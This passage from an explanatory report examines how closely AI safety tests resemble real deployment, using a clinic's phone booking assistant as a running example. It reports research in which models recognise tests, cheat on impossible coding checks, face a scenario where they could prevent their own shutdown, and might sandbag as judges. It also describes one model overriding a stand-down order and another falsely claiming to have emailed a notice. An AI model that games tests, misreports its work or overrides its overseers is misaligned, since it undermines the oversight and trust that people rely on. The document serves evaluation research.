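The clinic could run a cruder experiment without access to the network. It would add a sentence saying that the call is a test to the instructions for a random half of its test calls. Suppose the assistant reveals an appointment in 3 of 200 calls with the sentence and 14 of 200 without it. The difference is 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 9, so the clinic should not trust a low rate from any test the model might recognise. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence, because the model might ignore the sentence or already take every call to be a test.

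### Realism of the task and of the surroundings

Souly and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model may recognise a test. The surroundings may look artificial, for example when a tool returns an implausibly tidy result, or the task itself may be suspicious because models are rarely asked to do it in real use. A calendar full of patients called Prueba makes the surroundings look artificial, and the clinic can fix this by inventing more realistic names. But when a volunteer plays a husband asking about his wife's appointment, the request itself is suspicious, and better acting won't change that.

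To tell the two apart, AISI used Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one language model plays the users and invents the results of the tested model's actions. AISI found that Petri often produced unrealistic tools and users, so AISI built a closer imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It then summarised tasks from its own staff's use of Claude Code and ran them through the imitation. Because the tasks were the same, any difference from the original transcripts had to come from the simulated environment.

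Three Claude models compared the imitations with the real transcripts. The best identified the test in only 62% of pairs, and the other two did worse than chance. When AISI used the same imitation for its sabotage scenarios, all three models could tell the tests from ordinary use. They often cited the sensitive situations and high stakes, so more realistic surroundings had solved only part of the problem.

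Awareness that comes from the task does not always invalidate a test. If real husbands make the same request, the model may be just as suspicious of them, in which case *r* would equal *s* in the formula. But many safety tests concern situations that models have not yet encountered in real use, so nobody knows how suspicious they would be of real cases.

### The realism win rate

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, developed this kind of comparison into a measure that could serve as a working definition of similarity. The *realism win rate* is the share of paired comparisons in which a judge ranks a test transcript as more realistic than a real one. A tester can calculate it in four steps:

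1. Pair a transcript of a test with a transcript of real use.
2. Put the two in random order, in case the judge tends to favour whichever comes first.
3. Tell the judge, usually a copy of the tested model, that one of them is a test, and ask which is more realistic.
4. Repeat this with many pairs and count how often the judge chooses the test.

A rate of 50% means that the judge cannot tell tests from real use overall, since guessing on randomly ordered pairs would pick the test as the real one half the time. At 10%, the judge correctly identifies the test in nine pairs out of ten. A rate far above 50% also shows that the judge can separate the two. If it picks the test as the real one in 83% of pairs, it is detecting a difference but mislabelling which is which. The average can also be 50% if short tests always fool the judge and long ones never do, so a tester should calculate the rate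 for each type of test as well.

Asking a model to rate transcripts one at a time works less well than asking it to compare two. When rating single transcripts, Sonnet 4.5 confidently classified some real conversations as tests, and its ratings clustered around a few values. In a paired comparison, even a model that would rate every transcript as a likely test has to choose which of the two is more likely to be one.

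Kissane and colleagues applied the measure to tests of whether a programming agent cheats. The agent had to repair a program without changing the checks on it, but one check was impossible to pass. When the simulating model had to invent the surroundings, the win rate averaged 4.6%. Giving it real instructions, tool definitions and program code raised the rate to 32.8%. In a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, the main obstacle was the task itself, as in AISI's sabotage tests. Real materials hardly helped until the scenario was rewritten. The rewrite raised the rate from near zero to 15.0%, and adding the real materials then brought it to 19.3%.

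Making the tests more realistic did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. The older Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more in the realistic versions, but the margin of error was wide. This suggests that the models' suspicion of being tested didn't drive the results. However, the judge still recognised about two in three of the more realistic tests as tests, so a model that changes its behaviour only when it is almost sure it is in real use might have behaved the same way in both versions.

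### Using the tested model to improve its own test

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues tried to raise the win rate further. They started from Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which already included measures to make tests more realistic, and kept 149 of its 181 test instructions. Each instruction describes something to investigate, such as whether the model will encourage a user's delusion, and the simulating model invents the conversation.

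Their main method, *critique refinement*, revises the simulating model's messages and tool results one at a time. The simulating model drafts a message or tool result, a copy of the tested model criticises whatever makes it look like a test, and the simulating model rewrites it. Another copy of the tested model then compares the two versions and keeps the one that looks more like real use. In the main experiment, four drafts each went through two rounds of refinement, and a knockout tournament then selected one of the four resulting versions.

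To calculate the win rate, a copy of the tested model compared each test with 40 real transcripts. Twenty came from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and twenty from safety researchers' use of Claude Code. The last column shows what happened to a score for concerning behaviour, which two other models assigned:

| Tested model | Win rate, ordinary Petri | Win rate, critique refinement | Concerning behaviour |
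|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

The improvement is large in relative terms, but the models still identified most of the tests. Even after refinement, Opus 4.8 picked out the test in 93% of pairs. The models also mentioned tests less often, though GPT-5.5 had rarely mentioned them before. One researcher rated 65 transcripts, mostly without knowing which method had produced them, and the ratings also showed an improvement for all four models.

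The other method, DISH, places the tested model inside the real harness of a programming product, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, while the simulator supplies the results. On 24 programming tests, DISH raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. The other three models gained at most 2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Combining DISH with critique refinement gave the highest win rate for every model.

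Ahlqvist and colleagues also repeated AISI's check, using the opening requests from 50 real Claude Code sessions to hold the task constant. Even with the best single method, the win rate stayed below 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. AISI's win rates with earlier models were much closer to 50%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different transcripts, but it fits the worry that newer models are better at noticing artificial surroundings.

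### More realistic tests that test something else

Critique refinement can weaken a test, because the easiest way to make a test look real is often to remove the part that tests the model. If the husband in the clinic's test call stops asking about his wife and books an appointment for himself, the call becomes more natural but no longer works as a test. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore had models score how faithfully each conversation followed its instruction. The score fell for all four tested models, including a drop from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

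The cause was GPT-5.5's work as a critic. Only 9% of its critiques took the test's specific aim into account, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's. When Opus 4.8 replaced GPT-5.5 as critic in a small follow-up experiment, the conversations stayed closer to their instructions. The win rate also improved in the tests that followed their instructions, so the gains didn't come only from abandoning the test.

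The mixed effect on concerning behaviour is harder to interpret. It might seem to show that three models had been behaving well because they recognised the tests. But refinement also changed what the models faced. The conversations became longer, approached the harmful request more gradually and put less pressure on the model. Two cases show how much this mattered:

- GPT-5.5 monitored a power station. In the ordinary test, it found falsified emissions reports, received an order to stand down, and later overrode it to send an external alert. In the refined test, nobody gave such an order and a manager was available, so it raised one alert through the approved channel.
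- Sonnet 4.6 played the shopping assistant of an illegal drug market. When the instructions said so openly, it refused every request. When they resembled ordinary shop software and the customer chatted about reliable sellers, it searched for them and returned a ranked list, and only refused a turn later.

Either change could have happened without evaluation awareness. GPT-5.5 no longer had the same provocation, and Sonnet 4.6 may have been slower to recognise harm in a polite request. Ahlqvist and colleagues also cite a study of Gemini agents in which more realistic surroundings and fewer nudges to misbehave cut measured sabotage to nearly zero. Greater realism can therefore increase or decrease the misbehaviour a test finds.

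Testing can still find faults that matter more to users. In the longer refined conversations, Opus 4.8 sometimes claimed to have done things it had not, such as emailing a notice when it had no email tool. A clinic should worry about this more than about power stations, because an assistant that reports a booking it never made leaves a patient without an appointment.

The extra computing could also have been used for longer tests. When Ahlqvist and colleagues gave the ordinary simulator 235 turns instead of 30, so that it could try several approaches, it brought out more concerning behaviour than critique refinement did. But even the most realistic of these attempts had a win rate of only 18% with Sonnet 4.6, against 28% for critique refinement on the same comparisons. Longer tests are therefore better for finding a model's worst behaviour, while refined tests are better for finding how it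 behaves when it is less likely to suspect a test.

### Tests built from production conversations

A developer can reuse real conversations instead of imitating them. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations from users who allowed their data to be used for improving models, and removed identifying information. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had a different model write the next reply. Other models then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, which gave a forecast of how often each would occur after release. The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations.

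GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of these tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. This means *r* and *s* in the formula were nearly equal, so evaluation awareness could hardly distort the result, at least if the model's answers when asked reflect what it suspects while working. The similarity is not surprising, because everything in these tests before the final reply is real.

The forecasts were useful but uneven. In 13 cases, the rate of disallowed content changed by at least half between releases. The forecasts predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these, while tests made from deliberately difficult conversations did so in 7. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts across all categories were not clearly better than assuming that nothing would change. The worst forecast was for how often the model used the web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search.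 Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. They attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the test software and the production software.

Tools are a particular problem because a new model may take actions that the old one never took. OpenAI therefore had a language model imitate the tools in about 120,000 of its employees' sessions with Codex. Without extra information, the imitation led a judge to mistake the simulated session for the real one in 11.6% of pairs. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model had the original conversation, the matching program code, a database of earlier tool results and read-only access to online services. But the judge was based on GPT-5.4, an older model than the GPT-5.5 that produced the simulated sessions, and a stronger judge might have done better.

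Reused conversations also can't show much about events that are very rare or new. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. When people begin to use a model differently, the old conversations no longer represent current use. The ChatGPT study left out business customers' conversations and traffic from other companies' products, so it would not cover a clinic that buys access to a model and connects it to a telephone.

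OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't see such conversations because they are private. As a partial substitute, Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons, forecasts based on WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more, which is better than chance but far from reliable. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations.

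### Where the win rate fails as a definition

A standard could require a win rate of at least 40% before a company calls its test conditions similar to deployment. An auditor could check this requirement, unlike NIST's wording, but the result would depend heavily on the judge. In one set of experiments by Ahlqvist and colleagues, where each model judged tests of itself, ordinary Petri tests had a win rate of 3% with Opus 4.7, 12% with Sonnet 4.6 and 66% with the smaller Haiku 4.5. The tests of Haiku 4.5 would have met the standard without any improvement.

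The judge's win rate is a reasonable measure if the only concern is whether this particular model can recognise a test. It is a poor measure of similarity in general, because a difference between the test and real use can change the result even if the judge doesn't notice it. For example, a model might find transcripts of clear speech as realistic as transcripts from a bad telephone line, but still book more wrong appointments from the bad-line transcripts. The win rate also applies only to the version of the model that acted as judge, so it could change when the model is updated.

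Another weakness of using the tested model as judge is that it could conceal its ability by giving wrong answers on purpose, which would push the rate towards 50%. In critique refinement, it would also help design its own test. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of concealment and expect testers could detect it in current models, but they did not investigate it. A tester could add an independent judge, though a different model may notice different things.

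The set of real transcripts matters just as much, because a small set can easily mislead. The nearly 6,000 pairs in Ahlqvist and colleagues' main experiment came from 149 tests and only 40 real transcripts. With Sonnet 4.6, the attempts chosen as the most realistic of several had a win rate of about 26% on the 20 transcripts used to select them, but only 18% on transcripts not used in the selection.

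Some real conversations also look fake. When Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 compare real transcripts with one another, it tended to rank those with harmful requests as the least realistic. A good test of such a request may therefore never reach 50% against ordinary conversations. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) addresses this by including 10 sessions in which a model misbehaved among its 30 comparison sessions, so that misbehaviour alone doesn't give a test away. It also starts each test from a real session and checks whether the continuation scores worse than that session, so the target is the real session's score instead of a fixed 50%.

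The opposite problem is a test that looks real but represents something that rarely happens. The clinic could write 200 convincing calls from patients with identical names and reach a win rate of 50%, even though only one in 500 real calls is like that. The judge compares individual transcripts, so the win rate doesn't measure whether the mix of calls matches real use.

Before the line opens, the clinic also has no real transcripts of its assistant to compare with the test calls. Recordings of its receptionists wouldn't work, because the judge could notice that a human was answering. The clinic could collect its first real transcripts while a receptionist still approves every booking, then have a copy of the model compare them with the earlier test calls. If the model can tell them apart, its explanations may show why, and the clinic can fix the names in the calendar or how its volunteers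 behave before it tests the next version.

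## Defining similarity by listing the operating conditions

Before the line opens, the clinic has no real calls to compare with its test calls, but it can list who will call, in what language, from where and for what. Such a list is an *operating envelope*, the set of conditions, with their ranges, in which a system should work. Test conditions could be defined as similar to deployment if the tests cover everything in the envelope. An auditor could then reject the company's English results because the clinic's list includes Spanish, without having to judge how different the two languages are.

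Someone still has to decide which operating conditions belong on the list and how many tests are enough to cover them. Engineers of cars, aircraft and weapons have worked on both problems for much longer than developers of language models have.

### Envelopes for cars and aircraft

Engineers of automated cars call the envelope an *operational design domain*. SAE J3016, the engineering society SAE International's standard on levels of driving automation, uses the term for the conditions in which a driving system is designed to function, which can include the weather, time of day, location and type of road. One manufacturer might limit its system to motorways in dry daylight at up to 60 km/h. At dusk, the driver would have to take over or, at higher levels of automation, the car would have to bring itself to a safe stop. The envelope therefore limits how people use the system as well as what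 engineers have to test.

The SAE standard leaves the choice of conditions to the manufacturer. ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, adds a common structure by sorting conditions into scenery (such as roads and junctions), the environment (such as rain and light) and moving elements (such as other traffic and the car's own speed). This helps readers notice sooner when a manufacturer has listed rain without stating how heavy it is. Neither standard specifies how many tests the manufacturer must run in rain.

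In its guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks a company seeking approval to describe the range of each operating condition, how often different values occur, and how the conditions depend on one another. For example, a camera system that helps pilots find the runway might be intended for use from three kilometres away in clear air, but only from one kilometre in mist. Without the information on frequency, a developer could test a thousand landings in sunshine and one in mist and claim to have covered both. The company also has to show that its data are complete and representative of the operating conditions, and the system has to detect when its inputs fall outside them.

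The clinic's operating conditions also depend on each other. The clinic might let the assistant cancel an appointment for any adult patient who calls, but cancel a child's appointment only if a parent calls. Listing callers and requests separately would leave out this rule.

### Military tests with ordinary crews

Armed forces put more weight on who uses the equipment. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes the two phases of traditional US Air Force testing. In *developmental testing*, engineers check whether a system meets its technical specification and the contract. In *operational testing*, the Air Force measures whether the system can accomplish a mission "when used by representative personnel" in the planned environment. A system that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing.

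The test plan sets numerical thresholds for the system's performance but not for how realistic the test must be. The conditions only have to be as close as possible to those expected in combat. Even after about 70 years of practice in the field, testers still rely on their own and commanders' judgment of what is realistic enough. That works better in an organisation that runs both the tests and the missions than it would between a software company and a clinic.

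CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), a presentation from the US Defense Department's office for digital technology and AI, divides the work into four parts:

- the AI model and its data
- the model within a larger system
- the system's ability to help people understand a situation and make decisions
- representative missions in a realistic environment against realistic adversaries.

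The company has done only the first of these for the clinic. If the clinic did all four, it could also see where a fault comes from. For example, if an assistant worked well with the duplicate calendar and failed only when patients used it, the cause would more likely be the conversation than the booking software.

The National Academies committee concluded that the older two-phase system fails when applied to AI because it makes a clean break between the phases, while developers have to keep retraining and retesting a model as conditions change. The committee was also certain that deployed models will encounter conditions missing from their training data. Since then, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) has set procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

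The committee also describes a way to find conditions that nobody listed. Some developers of automated vehicles save the data from moments when the AI and the human driver disagree. While a receptionist still approves each booking, the clinic could likewise save every call in which she changes the assistant's proposal. If many of these calls share a feature, such as a caller booking for two children at once, the clinic has found a condition missing from its envelope.

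### Proposals for AI systems

Several groups have proposed ways to describe a deployment and plan tests for it. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) outlines an international standard on TEVV, and its *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a separate draft report on building a custom assessment. Staff of NIST and Carnegie Mellon University have designed a worksheet for collecting use cases, and *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of it in finance. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a method for identifying what matters in a particular workplace. This work is part of the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), the programme behind the large user panels that Schwartz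 and Waters propose.

| Proposal | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| TEVV outline | Objectives and requirements, the use and its context, limits such as budget | A documented evaluation, including what testers could not measure |
| Use-case worksheet | Experts' entries on the use, the sector, users, intended outcomes, expected effects and measures of success | Detailed test scenarios |
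| Context specification | Knowledge from staff, users and people affected, plus documents and logs | A "Context Brief" on what to measure and where |
| TEVV-Athlon | An organisation's objectives for testing | A custom set of tests and an interpretation of the results |
| FRAME | Sponsors' needs and a panel of remote users | Regular indicators of usefulness, friction and resilience |

None of the five sets a threshold for "similar". Choong and colleagues explicitly call the degree of similarity that scenarios need for a valid comparison "an open research question". They are discussing comparisons between models tested in different scenarios, whereas the clinic wants to compare a test with real use. Both comparisons need the same measure of similarity, which is still missing.

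### Who knows enough to write the list

NIST's outline helps explain why the company can't write the envelope alone. For *verification*, the company needs only a specification, such as a rule that dates have the day first, and can check that the system meets it without knowing about the clinic. *Validation* requires knowledge of the use, its context and the organisation's own requirements. NIST notes that the end user has this knowledge but lacks the developer's technical insight.

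The clinic and the company therefore have to exchange information. The clinic knows that patients call from buses. The company may know that its model becomes unreliable when a conversation contains two people's dates of birth, which the clinic would not think to list. If either one writes the envelope alone, it will probably leave out conditions that only the other knows about.

Context specification is a way to find out what the clinic's own people know. An evaluation team starts with documents, logs and interviews, sorts people's concerns into a few defined properties, and links each property to something the team can observe. Holmes and colleagues suggest that language models can extract requirements from policies and logs, but the team usually learns about informal workarounds and time pressure only by talking to people. The clinic's written procedure may require callers to confirm a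 date of birth, while receptionists skip this step for regular patients whose voices they recognise. An assistant that follows the procedure would then behave quite differently from the service that patients are used to.

Part of the clinic's Context Brief might look like this:

| Concern | Property to measure | What to observe | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do patients get the appointment they asked for? | Booking accuracy | Calendar entries that match the request | Test calls |
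| Does the assistant save the receptionists work? | Rework | Minutes spent correcting bookings | A trial in the clinic |
| Do older patients give up? | Access | Calls that end without a booking, by age | A trial in the clinic |

The last column is the method's most useful contribution to the question of similarity. Holmes and colleagues distinguish between what an evaluator can infer from the model's outputs and what the evaluator has to observe in deployment. Test conditions can therefore be similar enough to deployment to support one claim but not another. For example, volunteers and a duplicate calendar may be enough to measure booking accuracy, but they won't show how much correcting the receptionists will do on a busy Monday.

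Holmes and colleagues' method is descriptive and doesn't prescribe controls or standards. Two teams could write different briefs for the same clinic, and the method doesn't determine which is right. This problem is less serious than it seems, because an auditor can compare the written briefs and ask, for example, why only one mentions older patients.

### From a list to test scenarios

Choong and colleagues start from a shorter description. Experts from financial firms filled in the six entries of the worksheet for uses such as writing credit memos and supporting staff in an internal call centre. The researchers then used a language model to expand these uses into 107 test scenarios in three stages, with people reviewing the output at each stage. The first stage produced titles and descriptions, the second added users, benefits, risks and metrics, and the third added a narrative and an evaluation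 objective.

This is much faster than asking experts to write every scenario, and reviewers can remove unrealistic ones before they multiply. But none of the worksheet's six entries covers language, form of input or tools. The clinic could fill it in truthfully with "booking appointments", "healthcare" and "patients", and still receive scenarios for an assistant that answers typed English. A good reviewer would notice, but a structure like the one in ISO 34503 wouldn't rely on that, because it would contain an empty field for language.

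The TEVV-Athlon covers the whole path from objectives to conclusions. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists its four stages:

1. articulate and organise
2. define and construct
3. apply and measure
4. synthesise and interrogate.

According to NIST, an organisation builds its assessment from *Events* and *Tools*, which produce data on *Blocks* related to what it wants to measure. For the clinic, an Event might be a morning of calls from volunteers, a Tool might be the program that compares the calendar with what each caller wanted, and a Block might be wrong bookings.

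Marks, a consultant on governance and risk, welcomes the draft's lack of a standard list of tests. He has seen organisations become good at proving that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. NIST similarly warns in the draft about Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, if buyers rewarded companies for covering many conditions, a company could add 50 easy ones.

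Marks is right about checklists, but the draft's flexibility would let the company choose "answers typed questions in English" as its objective, go through all four stages properly, and present the result to the clinic. One question Marks would ask before relying on an evaluation is what the testers didn't test. The clinic can answer that only if it has its own list to compare with the company's. NIST could, without prescribing any conditions, ask every organisation to write its envelope before testing begins, and the draft would lose very little of its flexibility.

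Schwartz and Waters's FRAME would save effort differently, by having sponsors share a "testing sandbox" built around the user panels so that each organisation doesn't have to build its own tests. A "metrics hub" would turn the observations into indicators that organisations can use. The aim is to let sectors assess AI "in conditions similar to their own" without revealing private data. That phrase is close to NIST's wording in MEASURE 2.3 and also leaves "similar" undefined.

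A shared panel could save a small clinic a lot of money, but the panel's conditions would be an average of many organisations' needs. FRAME also replaces high-stakes tasks with safer stand-ins to protect participants. Panel members who booked haircuts instead of medical appointments might speak more calmly and care less about mistakes. The clinic would have to compare the panel's conditions with its own envelope, as it does with the company's conditions.

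### The standard that has not yet appeared

NIST asked for comments on its TEVV outline by 12 September 2025 so that it could write a full "zero draft", its name for a preliminary standard that others finish. The project page, last updated on 30 July 2026, still listed only the outline for TEVV. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026) reports that the project's first zero draft was on documenting AI systems. The TEVV-Athlon report, which came out in August and was open for comment until 6 October 2026, is a separate document from the planned TEVV zero draft.

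A zero draft would probably not define "similar" either. NIST intends it as an overarching framework and thinks testing methods are too unsettled to prescribe specifics. The draft would go first to the American committee on AI standards and then, if both bodies accept it, to an international one. NIST expects no more influence over the final text than any other contributor.

Industry groups responded to the outline in September 2025. Richards (2025), in *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV*, praised the drafting process on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce. TechNet, whose members include developers and deployers, welcomed the chance to contribute in its *Comment on NIST Zero Draft for AI TEVV* (2025). The Frontier Model Forum (2025) asked NIST to treat models and systems separately and to write separate guidance for general-purpose AI, arguing that nobody can specify its capabilities and risks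 as fully as those of a narrow model. That argument is also the main objection to operating envelopes, but even a complete envelope is hard to test.

### Sixteen calls for 1,024 combinations

NIST warns in the outline of a "combinatorial explosion" of situations that an evaluator might want to test. Suppose the clinic's envelope has only five conditions with four values each:

- the caller's way of speaking (standard Spanish, Spanish mixed with English, an unfamiliar regional accent, or Spanish as a second language)
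- the place (a quiet room, a kitchen with children, a bus, or a street)
- the caller (a patient, parent, spouse or carer)
- the request (to book, move, cancel or check an appointment)
- the calendar (open, nearly full, full, or slow to respond).

There are 4<sup>5</sup>, or 1,024, combinations. At five minutes a call, testing each once would take about 85 hours. But if the clinic only wants every pair of values to occur together at least once, which is called *pairwise coverage*, 16 calls are enough. Each cell in the table below is one call and lists the caller, the request and the state of the calendar.

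| | Quiet room | Kitchen with children | Bus | Street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard Spanish** | patient, book, open | parent, cancel, slow | spouse, check, nearly full | carer, move, full |
| **Mixed with English** | parent, move, nearly full | patient, check, full | carer, cancel, open | spouse, book, slow |
| **Regional accent** | spouse, cancel, full | carer, book, nearly full | patient, move, slow | parent, check, open |
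| **Second language** | carer, check, slow | spouse, move, open | parent, book, full | patient, cancel, nearly full |

Any two values from different conditions, such as "parent" and "bus", occur together in exactly one call. The five conditions form 10 pairs, and each pair of conditions has 4 × 4 pairs of values, which makes 160 pairs of values in total. Each call contains 10 of them, so covering them all takes at least 16 calls, the number in this set.

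Pairwise tests are popular because researchers who studied failures in conventional software found that one or two conditions were enough to trigger most of them. An assistant that can't handle a full calendar will fail in all four calls with a full calendar. If an assistant fails only when a parent asks to book into a full calendar, the 16 calls will reveal the fault only because they happen to include that combination.

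### What pairwise coverage misses

The 16 calls miss most faults that occur only when three conditions are present at once. Suppose the assistant moves an appointment by cancelling the old one and then booking the new one. A child in the kitchen speaks while the slow calendar is still processing the cancellation. The assistant mistakes the child's voice for a new request and never books the new appointment, so the patient is left without one.

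One test call comes from a kitchen and has a slow calendar, but the caller only wants to cancel, so there is no second step to lose. Another comes from a kitchen and is about moving an appointment, but the calendar responds quickly. A third is about moving an appointment with a slow calendar, but the caller is on a bus with no child. All three calls could go perfectly, but none combines all the conditions.

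There are 640 possible triples of values in the clinic's envelope, and the 16 calls contain 160 of them, or a quarter. Broader coverage gets expensive quickly:

| Every combination of | Fewest calls needed | Share of the 1,024 full combinations |
|---|---|---|
| One value | 4 | 0.4% |
| Two values | 16 | 1.6% |
| Three values | 64 | 6.3% |
| Four values | 256 | 25% |
| Five values | 1,024 | 100% |

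If a standard only required tests to "cover the envelope", a company could claim to have complied by including every value on the list in four calls, as the first row shows. The standard would have to state the level of coverage, and could reasonably require a higher one where a failure would do more harm.

Language models also don't respond the same way every time, unlike most of the software for which engineers developed pairwise testing. If a pair of conditions causes a failure in 20% of calls, a single call with that pair has an 80% chance of missing it. The clinic would need 14 such calls to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure (0.8<sup>14</sup> ≈ 0.04). Repeating the whole set 14 times would take 224 calls.

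The 16 calls are also poor evidence about the overall error rate. Even if the assistant made no mistakes in them, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 17%. And a quarter of the test calls are cancellations, which may be far rarer in real use. The clinic could reweight the results to match the real mix of calls, but it would need to know how often each kind occurs. It would do better to keep two sets of calls, one that covers unusual combinations to find faults and another that follows the ordinary mix to estimate the error rate.

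Testing every combination on the list still misses any condition that isn't on it. The clinic could test all 1,024 combinations and never include two patients named María García López. A single value can also cover very different conditions, since one bus may be nearly silent and another full of schoolchildren. Splitting "bus" into four kinds increases the number of combinations again, so whoever writes the list has to decide which differences are worth the extra tests.

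### When nobody can list all the uses

The Frontier Model Forum compares a general-purpose model with a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. Nobody can prove formally that the X-ray program won't make mistakes, but its inputs are X-rays and its output is a diagnosis, so a tester can list most of the conditions that matter. A general-purpose model's inputs and outputs are "much less tightly bounded", and its developer may not know in advance what it can do. The company in the example sold the same model to a clinic, and might next sell it to a law firm or a school. The developer can never finish listing every use, and if its envelope includes only some of them, the tests provide no evidence about the others.

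SAE's levels of driving automation include a similar distinction. A Level 4 car drives itself only under a limited set of operating conditions, while a Level 5 car would have to drive wherever a competent human reasonably could. A company that sells a general-purpose model for any lawful use is in effect making a Level 5 claim, and a limited set of operating conditions is little help in testing that claim.

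But the clinic doesn't need a Level 5 assistant. A deployer can restrict use to the conditions it has tested, rather than try to test every condition of use. The clinic can give the assistant only the calendar commands it needs, instruct it to handle only appointments, and have it transfer every other call to a receptionist. If these restrictions hold, nobody could use the booking line to draft a contract, even though the model would still be able to write one. The Forum's comment supports part of this reply, since the Forum notes that some risks depend on context and that evaluators can assess them meaningfully only in the finished application.

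A restriction to listed operating conditions is harder to enforce for a telephone assistant than for a car. A car can measure its speed and often detect rain. The clinic can control which tools the assistant has but not what callers say, so the assistant has to work out from the conversation whether a call still falls within those conditions. A mother who calls to book an appointment may mention a minute later that her son is struggling to breathe.

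Suppose 50 calls in every 1,000 fall outside the envelope. The assistant recognises 45 of them and transfers them, but tries to handle the other 5 itself. It also transfers 38 of the 950 ordinary calls by mistake. The receptionist therefore takes 83 calls, nearly half of them unnecessarily. If the clinic made the assistant cautious enough to miss only one call outside the envelope, the assistant might transfer 140 ordinary calls, and the receptionist would have little reason to want it.

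These numbers let the clinic put a limit on the harm from calls it hasn't tested. If the assistant gets 1% of the 912 ordinary bookings wrong, that is about 9 errors. Even if all 5 untested calls also ended in a wrong booking, the total would be 14 in 1,000, which is below the clinic's limit of 20. So the clinic doesn't have to predict every strange request, as long as the assistant recognises most of them and the worst outcome is a wrong booking. A low error rate isn't enough for calls like the one about the child who can't breathe, because missing even one could be fatal. The clinic should test emergencies separately and thoroughly, even though it doesn't want the assistant to handle them.

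Testers have to make calls from outside the envelope on purpose to measure how well the assistant recognises them. The figure of 5 missed calls in the example is therefore an estimate, and its accuracy depends on whether the testers' calls resemble the strange calls that patients make.

The right boundary for the clinic depends on what happens to callers the assistant turns away. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that evaluators often compare an AI system's risk with that of the available alternatives, including those without AI. During the day, the alternative is a receptionist, who will handle an unusual request better than an untested assistant. At eleven at night, it may be a recorded message. The clinic might then reasonably let the assistant take a caller's name and number in a situation where it would transfer the call during the day, but the clinic would have to add that task to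 the envelope and test it first.

Restricting use doesn't answer the objection for the company that makes the model, because its other customers may impose no restrictions and someone who gets round the safeguards won't keep to any list. The company still needs worst-case tests for dangerous capabilities, and these tests don't depend on a list of ordinary uses. For everyday reliability, it could publish the conditions it has tested and let each customer compare them with its own. The clinic would see that the company's list includes typed English but no tools, and would know which tests it had to run itself.

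An envelope can also grow without anyone deciding that it should. Once the line is open, the clinic may notice that many transferred callers want to renew a prescription. The model could probably do that, and a technician could add the permission in a few minutes. The booking tests would then no longer cover everything the assistant is allowed to do. Before turning the permission on, the clinic should add prescription renewals to the list, specify which drugs and callers it will accept, and test the assistant on them.

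## Defining similarity by measuring the difference

The clinic's list of operating conditions shows that nobody has tested prescription renewals, but not how many of them would go wrong. Evaluators can also define similarity by results. Test conditions would then count as similar if they gave nearly the same result as real use, even if they looked quite different. Evaluators who take this approach accept that the test differs from real use, then estimate how much the difference matters, report it, or check it against what happens after launch.

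### Recalculating a result for a different mix of cases

Suppose the clinic also puts its assistant on its website, where some patients type in English. Before launch, the company tests 1,000 requests, 900 typed in English and 100 spoken in Spanish. A request fails if the patient doesn't get the booking she asked for.

| Group | Failure rate | Share of the test | Share of real requests |
|---|---|---|---|
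| Typed English | 2% | 90% | 30% |
| Spoken Spanish | 12% | 10% | 70% |

The company reports an overall failure rate of 3%, because 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%. The clinic should expect a much higher rate:

failure rate in use = Σ *u*<sub>g</sub> × *f*<sub>g</sub> = 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 12% = 9%.

Here *u*<sub>g</sub> is the share of real requests that belong to group *g*, and *f*<sub>g</sub> is the failure rate in that group. Statisticians call this calculation reweighting. The assistant handles each kind of request as well as it did in the test. Its overall failure rate triples only because the mix of requests changed, which is called distribution shift.

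The company's test was sound, but its average was of little use to the clinic. If the company published the failure rate for each group, every customer could calculate the expected rate for its own mix of groups. For example, a law firm whose clients all type in English would expect a 2% failure rate.

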